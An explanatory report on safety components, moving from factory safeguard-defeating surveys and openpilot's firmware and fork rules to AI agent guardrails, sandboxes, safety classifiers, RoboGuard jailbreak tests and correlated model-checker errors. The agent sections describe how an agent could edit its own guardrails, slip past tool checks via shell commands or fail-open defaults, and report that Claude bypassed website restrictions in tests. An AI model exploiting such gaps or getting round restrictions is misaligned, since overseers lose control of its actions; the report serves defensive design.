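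An integrator who relies on a hardware backup also needs to check what controls it. Leveson's later article *The Therac-25* observes that software often controls the hardware backups still in use. A mechanical brake provides little independent protection if it needs a command to close from the same ROS computer it is backing up.

### Which tests to repeat

Some evidence remains valid when a component moves to another robot. A proof about the component's code, for instance, still applies if the version and settings stay the same and the proof's assumptions hold. Measurements of the old robot's brakes and delays don't transfer. For the stop component, the company with the heavier robot would need at least these tests:

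- **Braking:** Stop repeatedly from top speed with the heaviest load on the slipperiest floor the robot will use, and size the zone for the longest distance.
- **Delay:** Measure the time from an object entering the zone to the brakes taking effect while the computer is also running its most demanding tasks. The original robot's spare 15 cm allowed for only another 0.1 s.
- **Sensor coverage:** Place objects at different heights and angles, because the new robot's body or load may block the scanner.
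- **Conflicting commands:** Have the planner and a joystick request full speed while the safety component commands a stop.
- **Sensor failure:** Unplug the scanner while the robot is moving and measure how far it travels.

The company should repeat the affected tests when it changes the brakes, the computer or the software. It should also record why each protection exists. Leveson and Turner recommend writing down the reasons for design decisions so that later developers don't undo them by accident. If the record says only "Stop zone: 1.2 m", the next integrator could easily copy that distance to the wrong robot. Adding "for braking of at least 1.25 m/s²" lets them check whether the new robot brakes hard enough.

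Passing these tests doesn't make it safe to leave out the old robot's other protections. The company should first check how often those protections intervened. If a safety-rated controller stopped the old robot three times a week, for example, the planner may have a fault that nobody has noticed because the controller always caught it. Moving that planner to a robot without the controller would repeat AECL's mistake.

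## How often are safety components removed, and what discourages it?

Nobody has counted how many open-source robots run without the safety components their developers intended them to have. The closest figures come from factories, where researchers have asked safety experts how often people defeat safeguards by disabling, bridging or removing them. In open-source software, the company comma.ai, which publishes the driver-assistance system openpilot, tries to discourage removal by banning from its servers people who weaken the safety code.

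### Disabled safeguards in factories

The German research institute IFA surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace safety professionals. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that, on average, 27.2% of the machines in their companies had a defeated safeguard. On 17.2% of machines, workers disabled the safeguard for a particular task and restored it afterwards. On the other 10% it stayed disabled, which also endangers people who don't know the safeguard is off.

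The answers differed a lot between types of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Example | Respondents who said people defeat it often or permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Movable guard | A door that stops the machine when it opens | 45.4% |
| Fixed guard | A fence or a bolted cover | 32.1% |
| Protective device | A light barrier or a pressure-sensitive mat | 14.9% |

These are percentages of respondents, not of safeguards. DGUV attributes the low figure in the last row to workers finding such devices less of a hindrance. A worker can reach through a light barrier without opening anything, and the machine stops. But bridging a light barrier may also take more electrical knowledge than taping down a door switch, so the figures don't prove that convenience is the reason.

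All of these numbers are estimates by people who chose to take part. IFA recruited them at safety trade fairs and seminars and through trade journals and social media advertisements. People who have seen many defeated safeguards may be more willing to fill in the questionnaire, which would raise the estimates. But workers have good reason to hide a bridged switch from the safety officer, which would lower the estimates. At least one published result can't be right. According to the report, all of the 18.6% who consider defeating acceptable in some circumstances work in companies with fewer than 50 employees, but only 14% of the respondents came from such companies.

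An earlier German study is hard to compare with this one. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) surveyed about 1,000 experts and examined about 200 machines in detail. A press release from the time, on DGUV's website, reported that people permanently or temporarily defeated safeguards on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, compared with 27% in the newer survey. However, the newer report describes the old result as more than a third of all safeguards on metalworking machines. In the newer survey, respondents from wood and metal companies put the share of machines at 39.6%, so a comparison with that group would show no improvement. Still, 57.3% of the newer survey's respondents thought that defeating had become less common over the past ten years, while 18.5% thought it had become more common.

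Of the respondents, 25.7% knew of an accident in their companies caused by a defeated safeguard, and another 27.1% knew of a near miss. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) attributes an estimate of roughly 10,000 injuries a year to the same survey. The questionnaire asked only whether an accident had ever happened, so the yearly figure must come from another source.

### Why people disable them

Respondents said people defeat safeguards most often during troubleshooting and clearing faults (63.3% of respondents), setup and adjustment (52.1%), and repair (51.1%). In all these jobs, the worker needs to watch the machine move from close up, but the machine can't move while the guard door is open. If the manufacturer hasn't provided a safe mode for the job, the worker has to disable the guard or leave the job undone. DGUV reports that the 2006 project found cases where maintenance was impossible without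 bypassing a protective device.

Just over half of the respondents (50.7%) had come across a case in which a superior knew about a defeated safeguard, and only 16.9% could rule it out. Where superiors tolerated defeated safeguards, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. These respondents were also about twice as likely to report an accident (36.8% against 17.9%).

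DGUV takes these differences as a sign of managers' "huge influence". But part of the effect may come from the way IFA asked, because the same person supplied both answers, and someone who has seen many defeated safeguards is more likely to have met a manager who knew about one. SHP Online reports that HSE, the British safety regulator, has found that the practice often recurs within the same organisations. This gives DGUV's view some support, since the pattern would be surprising if defeating safeguards depended only on individual workers.

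Manufacturers can also set a bad example. Of the respondents, 21.3% had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat safeguards on site, mostly during installation and test runs. Several reported that fitters explained how to do it, or that machines arrived with a substitute actuator, a loose part that makes the switch register a closed door. Similarly, if an open-source tutorial switches off a safety node to get a demonstration running, readers may copy that setting to a working robot.

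### Removing the incentive

ISO 14119 is the standard for interlocks, the devices that stop a machine when someone opens a guard. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the final draft of the current edition, defines defeating an interlock to include anything a person could foreseeably do by hand or with "readily available objects", such as coins, adhesive tape, a screwdriver or a spare actuator.

Designers can make this harder with a coded actuator, such as an RFID tag on the door, that works only with a matching switch. Under the standard, coding is high-level if there are more than 1,000 different codes, so a tag taken from another machine will almost never work.

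The standard puts reducing the motive to defeat an interlock before making the interlock harder to defeat. Its clause on defeating is called "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat", and the table of contents published by DIN, the German standards body, lists system design first and additional measures last. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, which discusses the previous edition, explains that the designer first has to ask whether anyone would have a motive to defeat the interlock. If there is no motive, or the designer can remove it, no additional measures are necessary. If the motive remains, making interlocks harder to defeat only moves the problem elsewhere. Fortress sells interlocks, so it has little commercial reason to understate the value of stronger ones.

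Adding an operating mode can remove the motive for bypassing a safeguard, as ISO (2007) pointed out in an amendment to an earlier edition. For example, a machine could have a setup mode in which it moves slowly with the door open while the worker holds down a button. The worker can then see the tool move without bridging the door switch.

Designers can use IFA's rating method, now part of the standard, to find such motives before the machine is built. According to DGUV's *MaSeM*, the incentive depends on how much easier a task becomes without the safeguard, so the designer goes through the tasks one at a time, including cleaning and fault clearing. IBF Solutions' *Defeating of safeguards* lists common design faults that this check should find, including covers that block the view of the work and guards that workers have to open and close constantly. Separate DGUV guidance recommends involving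 the machine's future operators, who are likely to know about tasks the designer has forgotten.

### Which lessons apply to software?

The 27.2% figure describes what German safety experts believed about the machines in their own companies. It doesn't apply to open-source robots, because ROS integrators work with different equipment under different supervision.

The reasons for defeating safeguards probably carry over, because setting up and debugging a robot creates the same conflict. For example, integrators may switch off Nav2's Collision Monitor to let a robot approach its dock. Following the approach in ISO 14119, they would instead add a docking mode with a short stop zone and a speed limit of 0.1 m/s. At that speed, the warehouse vehicle from the earlier sections needs only about 5 mm to brake. If the docking program crashed, the vehicle would be left slow instead of unprotected, and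 someone would soon notice the slow speed and fix the problem.

Software differs from a machine guard in ways that matter for prevention:

- **Tools:** For open-source software, the readily available objects are a text editor and the complete source code. The closest thing to a coded actuator is a computer that runs only signed software, and that doesn't stop an integrator who holds the signing key.
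- **Scale:** A bridged door switch affects one machine. A changed line in a popular fork affects every robot that installs the next update.
- **Visibility:** Anyone walking past may notice tape on a switch, but nobody can see a changed setting from outside the robot. If the fork is public, however, a developer on another continent can compare it with the original in seconds.
- **Risk:** A worker who reaches into a press risks their own hand. A developer who shortens a stop zone is seldom the person standing in front of the robot, and so has less reason to be careful.

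### What openpilot's safety firmware blocks

openpilot steers, accelerates and brakes a car while the driver watches the road. comma.ai sells a $999 device to run it and lists more than 325 supported vehicles in *openpilot supports 325+ vehicles* (2026). The company gives the software away under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to change it.

The device has a camera that films the road and a neural network that plans the car's path. Other code on the device turns this plan into messages for the CAN bus, the network that connects the car's control units. Before the messages reach the car, they pass through a microcontroller board called the panda. Its firmware, a separate program written in C, controls which messages get through. The firmware's safety rules come from *opendbc*, comma.ai's project for communicating with cars.

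When the panda powers up, it sends nothing until the software on the main device selects the safety mode for the particular car, according to the *opendbc* README. The firmware then tracks whether openpilot may control the car, as comma.ai describes in an older blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*. A variable called `controls_allowed` becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it or presses the brake. While the variable is false, the firmware blocks control messages, regardless of the neural network's output.

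While openpilot is in control, the firmware also limits how strongly it can steer, accelerate and brake. According to comma.ai's *Safety* page, a car under the strongest permitted steering takes 0.9 s to move 1 m sideways. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m of room on each side, so if the network suddenly requested full steering, the car would reach the lane marking in just under 0.9 s. An attentive driver with their hands near the wheel has a fair chance of correcting that in time, but a driver looking at a phone does not.

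These rules protect the driver's ability to take over. They don't prevent collisions the way Nav2's Collision Monitor is meant to, because neither rule accounts for other traffic. If the network failed to recognise a stationary lorry, the firmware wouldn't stop the car from hitting it. The opendbc README lists automatic emergency braking among the project's longer-term goals.

### Does safety depend on the neural network?

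According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network or anything else that runs on the main device. comma.ai argues that the network can affect the car only through messages, which the firmware limits. Even the worst possible output can't move the car faster than the driver can correct it, and the driver can end it at any time with the brake. If the firmware blocks every message, the driver just drives the car. comma.ai concludes that, in a system that requires constant supervision, "doing nothing is always a safe option".

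This is a form of the Simplex architecture, with the driver as the backup, so comma.ai can release a new driving model without re-verifying the firmware's rules. But the design is only safe if the driver takes over whenever necessary. For example, if openpilot stopped steering at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a bend with a radius of 500 m and the car went straight on, it would be 0.9 m off its path after one second. That is enough to reach the lane marking, so the driver would have to react within that second.

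openpilot therefore includes driver monitoring, which uses a camera to detect distraction and alerts the driver. comma.ai made driver attention the first principle of its safety model, but the monitoring code runs on the main device and not in the firmware. It also uses a trained model. So comma.ai's claim is true only if "functional safety" excludes the driver's attention, on which the rest of the design relies. The company's current *Safety* page is more careful and calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient".

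Driver monitoring is easier to weaken than the brake rule because it runs as ordinary code on the main device, while the brake rule is in the panda's firmware. comma.ai couldn't easily move the monitoring into the firmware, because a small microcontroller can't run a camera model. The firmware could require a regular "driver is attentive" message from the main device before it allows control, but a modified device could send that message even if the driver were asleep.

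### How comma.ai tests the firmware

The README of *opendbc*, in a copy kept in a developer's fork, describes several automatic checks on the safety code:

| Check | How it works |
|---|---|
| MISRA C:2012 | An analysis tool searches for violations of a set of coding rules meant to avoid error-prone uses of C |
| Unit tests | Tests for every supported car variant verify the safety logic, such as which messages it blocks |
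| Line coverage | The unit tests have to run 100% of the lines in the safety code |
| Mutation test | Developers break MISRA rules on purpose to see whether the analysis tool notices |

The README of comma.ai's own panda repository, which Ecosyste.ms indexed in 2025, confirms all of these except the line coverage. It also describes a test on real panda hardware that installs the firmware, sends messages over every bus and measures delays.

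The unit tests have to be specific to each car because manufacturers use different messages. A rule that detects a brake press in a Toyota may not work in a Hyundai, in which case the driver could press the brake without ending openpilot's control.

Unit tests with full line coverage can still miss errors in the safety logic. Suppose the firmware should block any steering value above 300, and the unit tests try 100 and 1,000. Together they run every line, but if somebody changed the limit to 900 by mistake, both would still pass. A mutation test of the safety logic would make this kind of change and report that no unit test had caught it. The mutation test in the README, however, covers only the MISRA check. In February 2024, a developer opened a request on comma.ai's *Issues* page for the panda to extend mutation testing to the safety unit tests.

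comma.ai says that it observes the guidelines of the road vehicle standard ISO 26262. That isn't a certificate, and the company provides openpilot without any warranty of fitness. Outsiders can at least check the work themselves, since one command installs what they need and runs the tests on their own computer. Very few carmakers give the public that much access to their safety code.

### The rules for forks

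comma.ai can't use the MIT licence to stop people changing the safety code, so it attaches conditions to two things it does control, its trademark and its servers. Its *Safety* page sets these rules for forks:

- A fork must not disable or weaken driver monitoring.
- It must not disable or weaken the checks for excessive steering, acceleration or braking.
- If it changes any code in the `opendbc/safety` directory, it can't use the openpilot trademark. It must also keep the full safety test suite, pass every test and add tests for whatever it has changed.

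If a fork breaks these rules, comma.ai bans the developer and the fork's users from its servers. The trademark rule applies to every change in the directory, including improvements.

Keeping the safety code separate makes these rules much easier to enforce. Anyone can compare a fork's `opendbc/safety` directory with the original to see whether the developer has changed it. A developer might raise a steering limit and edit the matching test so that it still passes, but running comma.ai's original tests on the fork's code would reveal this. The rule against "nerfing" driver monitoring takes more judgement, because comma.ai's rules for forks don't specify how many seconds an alert can be delayed before it counts as nerfing.

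comma.ai also leaves people a lot of freedom elsewhere, which reduces the incentive to touch the safety code. The older blog post invites them to change the driving models, the user interface, the tuning, the device and the sensors. It also gives an example that resembles the extra operating modes in ISO 14119. At the time, pressing the accelerator ended openpilot's control, but GM's and Tesla's systems let drivers accelerate without switching off, and some openpilot users presumably wanted the same. The firmware had a setting that allowed this, so a fork could offer it without rewriting the brake rule. The current requirements mention only the brake pedal and the cancel button.

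### Forks that follow the rules and forks that don't

sunnypilot is a large fork that has adopted comma.ai's policy. sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* rules out weaker driver monitoring in its official versions. It also rules out software that keeps accelerating or braking after the driver presses the brake, or that resumes on its own when the driver releases it. Anyone who breaks the policy faces a ban from both projects' channels. bluepilot, which builds on sunnypilot, applies the same policy to its own users, so the rules have spread to a fork of a fork.

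sunnypilot's list is narrower than comma.ai's original brake rule, however. It covers acceleration and braking but doesn't mention steering, whereas comma.ai's blog post requires the brake to end all control. sunnypilot describes itself as complying with comma.ai's safety rules "as accurately as possible", which leaves some room for differences.

For years, outsiders couldn't check how closely sunnypilot followed the rules. Until July 2024, it removed the source of its panda safety code and released only the compiled form, according to sunnypilot's *A New Chapter* (2024). By then it had more than 2,500 monthly users. The project now develops the code in public, partly, it says, to make auditing easier. A separate safety component is easy to audit only if the fork publishes its source, which the MIT licence doesn't require.

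According to the README for Apilot, a fork for Hyundai and Kia cars, comma.ai put it on a list of bad or unsafe forks, probably because of changes to driver monitoring and "various convenience options". The README tells users that comma.ai will ban their device if they upload data, and advises anyone with doubts to install the official version. A note in Korean adds that the developer has modified the panda code, and that the device doesn't upload anything even when it is connected.

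Apilot includes convenience options that some drivers want. One switches cruise control on when the driver releases the brake, which looks very much like the automatic resumption that sunnypilot forbids. Another activates the system automatically once per trip, as soon as the driver has selected Drive and fastened the seat belt. In one configuration that uses the car's original wiring, Apilot's speed control also turns off the factory emergency braking, a safeguard separate from openpilot's own code. The README doesn't report how many people use Apilot or whether any have crashed.

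A dispute over a Ford fork is closer to the factory cases, because the developer disabled the checks to get something working. The only account is a forum thread, *Sent C&D on MIT Licensed Code*, in which the developer and a supporter tell their side. The steering in Ford cars stopped accepting openpilot's commands after 10 seconds. To get around this, the fork made the power steering register a low speed on the motorway, so that it would accept commands meant for automatic parking. The developer also set the panda to always let these messages through. When another participant objected that this removed the brake check, the developer replied that the main software still handled braking and that the panda protections would follow once the rest worked.

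Before this exchange, comma.ai's lawyers had sent the developer a letter calling the practice unsafe and demanding that the developer stop using the company's trademarks. The developer had removed the names but kept the code online, so the trademark rule had protected comma.ai's reputation without stopping Ford owners from getting the code.

### What a server ban can and can't do

A ban from comma.ai's servers matters most to drivers who value what they offer, such as access to recorded trips. Because comma.ai bans a fork's users along with its developer, a project with thousands of users could lose many of them by weakening a single check. This gives the maintainers of a large fork a strong reason to refuse such a change, even if some users ask for it. The risk of losing users may partly explain why sunnypilot and bluepilot display the policy so prominently, although neither project gives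 its reasons.

A ban from comma.ai's servers is a much weaker threat to drivers who don't need them. openpilot uploads driving data by default, but users can turn this off, according to the openpilot text that Apilot's README reproduces. They can also control a car without comma.ai's main device, using a PC with a webcam, a panda and a car harness. comma.ai is unlikely to discover a modified fork on such a PC if it never contacts the servers. Even if the company did, the ban would only cut off its online services, and the fork would keep steering the car.

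Bans may also give people with modified safety code a reason to stop uploading data, as Apilot did, which leaves comma.ai with less data on the cars it should worry about most. Fortress made a similar point about factory interlocks, where tougher measures can hide the problem.

comma.ai's release firmware makes removal harder by leaving out the mode that lets every message through, so a person who wants that mode has to compile the firmware and install it on the panda. This stops most drivers from doing it on impulse. But a fork's developer only has to do the work once, and then other people can install the result. Installation is easy because users enter the software's address when they set up comma.ai's device, which accepts a fork's address as well as the official one.

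comma.ai could close this route by building hardware that runs only firmware it has signed. That would also block many useful changes. Most support for new cars comes from volunteers, who have to write and test safety rules for a car before comma.ai can review them. A signed-only panda would need an exception for these developers, and anyone who wanted to remove the brake rule could apply for the same exception or buy different hardware.

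It is unknown whether comma.ai's current policy reduces the number of unsafe cars, because its rules don't include figures on bans or on the forks that drivers install. Researchers could start by comparing the safety directory in every public fork with the official version. The panda repository alone had 828 forks on GitHub in April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, though many were probably made only to contribute a fix. The comparison would take a script and a few hours, and would show how many developers have published weaker safety rules. It would miss private copies and couldn't show how many cars run each version.

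## Should an AI agent's safety checks sit outside the model?

An AI agent needs some safety checks outside its model, because training doesn't prevent every harmful action and a skilled attacker can get around that training. The most dependable external checks are simple limits enforced by another process or the operating system. These limits can't judge what an action means, so the agent also needs a model to do that, either its own or a second one.

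### From a request to an action

Suppose the company that runs the warehouse vehicles tells an agent, "Find out why vehicle 12 stopped last night and post a summary on the issue tracker." A developer built the agent with OpenAI's Agents SDK, an open-source framework, and runs it in OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can use. The request goes through six steps:

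1. The user sends the request, and an input guardrail checks it for misuse.
2. After reading the logs, the model proposes an action, here a call to a function named `post_summary`.
3. A tool guardrail checks the call, for instance for passwords that the model copied from a log.
4. A permission rule pauses the run until an employee approves the post.
5. The sandbox checks whether this program may connect to the tracker's address.
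6. The function sends the summary.

The developer has to write the guardrails and choose which functions need approval. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an input guardrail starts at the same time as the model by default, which saves time, but the model may already have run a tool when the guardrail triggers. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends making the guardrail finish before the model starts when starting the agent is too costly or risky.

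Tool guardrails cover only functions the developer has defined as tools, not the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files or controlling a computer. If the model posted the summary with a shell command instead of `post_summary`, no tool guardrail would check it for passwords. According to a later version of OpenAI's guide, tool guardrails also don't cover handoffs, in which one agent passes the job to another. Input guardrails run only on the first agent and output guardrails only on the last, so in a chain of three agents the middle one has neither.

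OpenShell would still check the shell command's network connection. Its policy lists the permitted addresses and the programs that may connect to them. If only Python may contact the tracker, OpenShell blocks a post sent with the command-line program curl.

### Which checks could the agent switch off?

A guardrail in the Agents SDK is a function in the same program as the agent. An agent that can run shell commands might be able to edit that function's source file, and the change would take effect the next time the program starts. OpenShell makes the folders `/sandbox` and `/tmp` writable by default, so if an integrator keeps the agent's code there, the agent could edit its own guardrails. Moving the code to a read-only folder prevents this.

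OpenShell enforces its rules from outside the agent's process, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. The operating system's kernel denies access to files that the policy doesn't list and blocks system calls that could help a program escape the sandbox. A separate proxy program checks outbound connections. The sandbox's network leads only to this proxy, so a program that ignores its proxy settings can't connect any other way. The operator can change the network rules while the agent is running, but has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one to change the file or process rules.

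NVIDIA describes these policies as "out of reach of the agent". That holds as long as the agent can't exploit a bug in the kernel or the proxy, or obtain the operator's login.

This kind of separation matters because a model may try to get around a restriction that blocks its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that its model Claude took on real websites, some of them to get around restrictions. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

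### What OpenShell lets through

OpenShell blocks every outbound connection that its policy doesn't list and asks the operator whether to allow it. An approval lasts until somebody destroys the sandbox.

The default check for a listed address is much weaker, because the proxy checks the address, port and program, then relays the traffic without inspecting individual requests. The agent in the example could therefore upload customer data to the tracker or, if its account allows it, delete issues there.

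An integrator can add rules for individual requests, for instance to allow reading and posting but not deleting. By default, however, the proxy logs a forbidden request and still forwards it. The integrator has to change a setting from `audit` to `enforce` to block it. NVIDIA recommends starting with `audit`, so that a mistaken rule doesn't interrupt the agent's work. That is sensible, but if the integrator forgets to switch to `enforce`, the agent can still delete issues.

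The file limits have a similar weakness. If the kernel doesn't support them, or OpenShell can't open one of the listed folders, the sandbox starts without those restrictions and reports a serious finding. The integrator can choose a stricter setting that stops the sandbox from starting in either case.

According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, the default policy works for Anthropic's Claude Code without changes, but OpenAI's Codex needs a complete custom policy. A developer who just wants Codex to run may write a policy that lets any program contact an address, which NVIDIA lists as a common mistake.

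### Reusing a safety classifier

A guardrail that has to judge meaning usually needs a model of its own. OpenAI publishes an open-weight one, gpt-oss-safeguard, under the Apache 2.0 licence. A developer writes a policy in plain language, such as "Flag any text that reveals a customer's address", and the model labels texts according to it. Another project can reuse the model without retraining it by writing a different policy.

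The accuracy of gpt-oss-safeguard is limited. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), each test text was labeled under several policies, and the larger version of the classifier got every label right on 46.3% of the texts. OpenAI's general model gpt-5-thinking did so on 43.2%, and gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI trained the classifier, on 32.5%. The test is strict, since with five policies a model could get 86% of the individual labels right and still score only about 46%. On an older moderation test, gpt-oss-safeguard's F1 score, which falls with both missed harm and false alarms, was 82.9%.

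According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which can also be slow. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which texts to send to a similar internal tool. Sometimes that tool checks a text only after the user has received a reply. This can work for a chat message, which a moderator can delete, but checking a robot arm's action after it has moved can't prevent it from hitting someone.

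The code that calls a classifier can fail too. In OpenAI's separate Guardrails library, a check that can't run counts as passed by default, so a misspelled model name could disable the check while the agent seems to work normally. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe mode", although in machine safety a fail-safe device stops the machine when the device breaks. To get an error instead, the developer has to switch on a strict mode.

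| Component | Active by default | What the integrator has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Agents SDK guardrails | None | The guardrails themselves, approval rules and another check for the built-in tools |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Nothing, since it only labels the texts it receives | A policy, and code that blocks an action because of a label |
| OpenShell | A list of permitted addresses, limits on system calls, and file limits if the kernel supports them | Rules for individual requests, `enforce` mode, strict file limits and a policy for most other agents |

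### Training the model or adding two gates

Kim and colleagues argue in their February 2026 position paper that training safety into a robot's model isn't enough, but they first set out the case for it. Supporters of this approach want safe behaviour to come from the model's own decisions. Developers can train the model on human feedback or written principles, or include safety from the start of training. This can improve its behaviour in many situations that no written rule covers. It also keeps the model from repeatedly proposing actions that a separate safety component rejects.

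Kim and colleagues object that there is no barrier between a bad decision and the motors. They also object that a model can still fail in unfamiliar surroundings, and that serious accidents are too rare in real-world data for the model to learn much about them.

They are also critical of external checks that cover only one kind of danger. A collision filter can't recognise that handing someone a knife may be dangerous in a particular situation. A language model might recognise it, but can't react fast enough to prevent a collision. They therefore propose a monitoring layer that assesses risks, and two gates that act on its results:

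- The decision gate checks a plan before the robot carries it out. It can reject the plan or ask the user what they meant.
- The action gate checks each command on its way to the motors, and changes or blocks it if it would break a physical limit.

In the main example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze with the pan in its hand. In the proposed design, the monitoring layer defines a zone around the child that the robot must not enter. The zone extends 1.0 m because the pan is hot, compared with 0.3 m if a collision were the only risk. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep that distance. The robot slows down, takes another route and puts the pan down further away.

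The example makes a good case for coordinating the two gates, since two components that each apply their strictest rule can leave the robot with no safe action. But it is a thought experiment, and Kim and colleagues don't test the design. The 1.0 m zone also depends on software that recognises both the child and the hot pan. If that software classifies the pan as cold, the action gate will enforce the wrong distance even though it is working as designed.

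Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a decision gate built on a large model can be slow. They suggest that the action gate apply cautious limits until the decision gate finishes. In the pan example, the robot could slow down immediately and choose a new route once the decision gate has finished.

### Testing RoboGuard with jailbreaks

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces and tests RoboGuard, a decision gate for robots whose plans come from a large language model. RoboGuard's designer writes rules such as "do not harm others". While the robot works, a second language model combines these rules with the robot's current map and produces exact constraints, for example "never go to region 1". An ordinary algorithm then checks the plan against the constraints. If the plan breaks one, the algorithm replaces it with a plan that doesn't.

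Because the second model never sees the user's request, the user can't directly target that model with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety training.

The team tested seven kinds of harm, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person. They phrased each in ten ways and tried the 70 prompts in three types of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per attack.

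| How the team asked for the harmful action | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| As a scene from a superhero film | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| With jailbreaks that another model wrote for the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| With jailbreaks written by a model that could see RoboGuard's rules, map and reasoning | Not tested | 5.2% |

In the first row, the planner's model refused almost every direct request on its own, which supports the case for training. The next two rows show that a determined user can easily defeat that training. RoboGuard stopped most of these attacks, though about 1 in 19 still succeeded when the attacker could see how it worked.

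On a real wheeled robot, jailbreaks succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none of the 35 with it. Because the sample is small, the true success rate with RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8%.

The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. The robot completed all ten kinds of safe task with and without RoboGuard, but most of these tasks, such as "Inspect the plant" or counting chairs, were far from breaking any rule. A better test would include harmless requests that look dangerous, such as bringing a hammer to a carpenter. In tests with two other sets of rules, for disaster response and construction sites, the robot again completed every safe task, and RoboGuard let through one unsafe action across both sets.

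RoboGuard's algorithm provably enforces the constraints it receives, so the remaining failures came from missing or wrong constraints. To write the right ones, the second model sometimes had to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon. It also had to reason step by step first. Without that reasoning, the jailbreak success rate in one group of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, or to 25.7% when the model's answers were also more random.

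Each RoboGuard check used one query and about 4,300 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Ravichandran and colleagues consider this fast enough for checking plans while the robot works, but they don't give the delay in seconds. If a query took 2 s, the warehouse vehicle would travel 3 m before the check finished, so RoboGuard couldn't replace an emergency stop.

### A plug-in safety layer for a robot arm

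In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an action gate called AEGIS that works with existing vision-language-action models without retraining them. A vision-language model first names the object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton". Other software locates the object with depth cameras and encloses it in an ellipsoid. A safety filter of the kind described earlier then changes a movement only if it would bring the robot's hand too close to the ellipsoid.

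The team placed obstacles in 16 simulated household tasks. Each task had two arrangements, and each arrangement was tested 50 times, for a total of 1,600 trials. The table compares the model π0.5 with and without AEGIS when the robot's hand could both move and rotate.

| Group of tasks | No collision, model alone | No collision, with AEGIS | Task completed, model alone | Task completed, with AEGIS |
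|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

AEGIS made collisions much rarer and usually helped the robot finish its task. Without it, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which could then hide the object the robot was supposed to pick up.

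On the long tasks, however, the robot completed fewer with AEGIS than without it. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones. The model may then behave erratically and never return to its task. This is probably more likely to happen during longer tasks. But when the hand could move but not rotate, AEGIS raised success on the long tasks from 35.8% to 43.8%, so the drop isn't inevitable.

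Putting the limits inside the model's action generation might reduce this problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) describes a design that applies safety constraints while the model is still forming a movement. This design is partway between modular and built-in safety. The constraints remain explicit, so an auditor can read them, but they would be harder to move to a model that generates actions differently.

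Collisions occurred in 31% of trials with AEGIS, despite its mathematical guarantee that the hand won't hit the obstacle. The guarantee holds only if the software has identified the obstacle and enclosed it completely. The software sometimes chose the wrong object, put the enclosure in the wrong place or made it too small. AEGIS also protects only the hand, so the rest of the arm could hit something. The team tested AEGIS on a real arm too, but published those results as a video rather than as counts, so they don't establish how well it works outside simulation.

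The safety calculation added 0.356 ms to each step, less than 2% of the total. That figure almost certainly excludes the time a large vision-language model takes to identify the obstacle, which is far longer. The calculation might not account for a person who reached into the workspace after the obstacle was identified, and Hu and colleagues leave fast-moving obstacles to future work.

### Do two models make the same mistakes?

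Many guardrails use one language model to check another. If both were trained on similar data, the checker may approve the mistakes it should catch.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. The result depends on each model's error rate, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated:

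shared errors = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose an agent's model and its checker each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family, in one version of their test. With that value, both models accept 9.8%:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.16 ≈ 0.098

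An integrator who chose a checker from another family, for which the average correlation was 0.26, would reduce the shared errors only to 8.2%. A checker from the same family that accepts 10% of false claims instead of 20% would reduce them to 6.3%, so accuracy matters more than family in this example.

Pairing models from different families made little difference to how often both accepted a false claim. Across 15 open-weight models and five datasets, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, the rates were 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. The models judged fixed statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", so the percentages may be quite different for robot plans.

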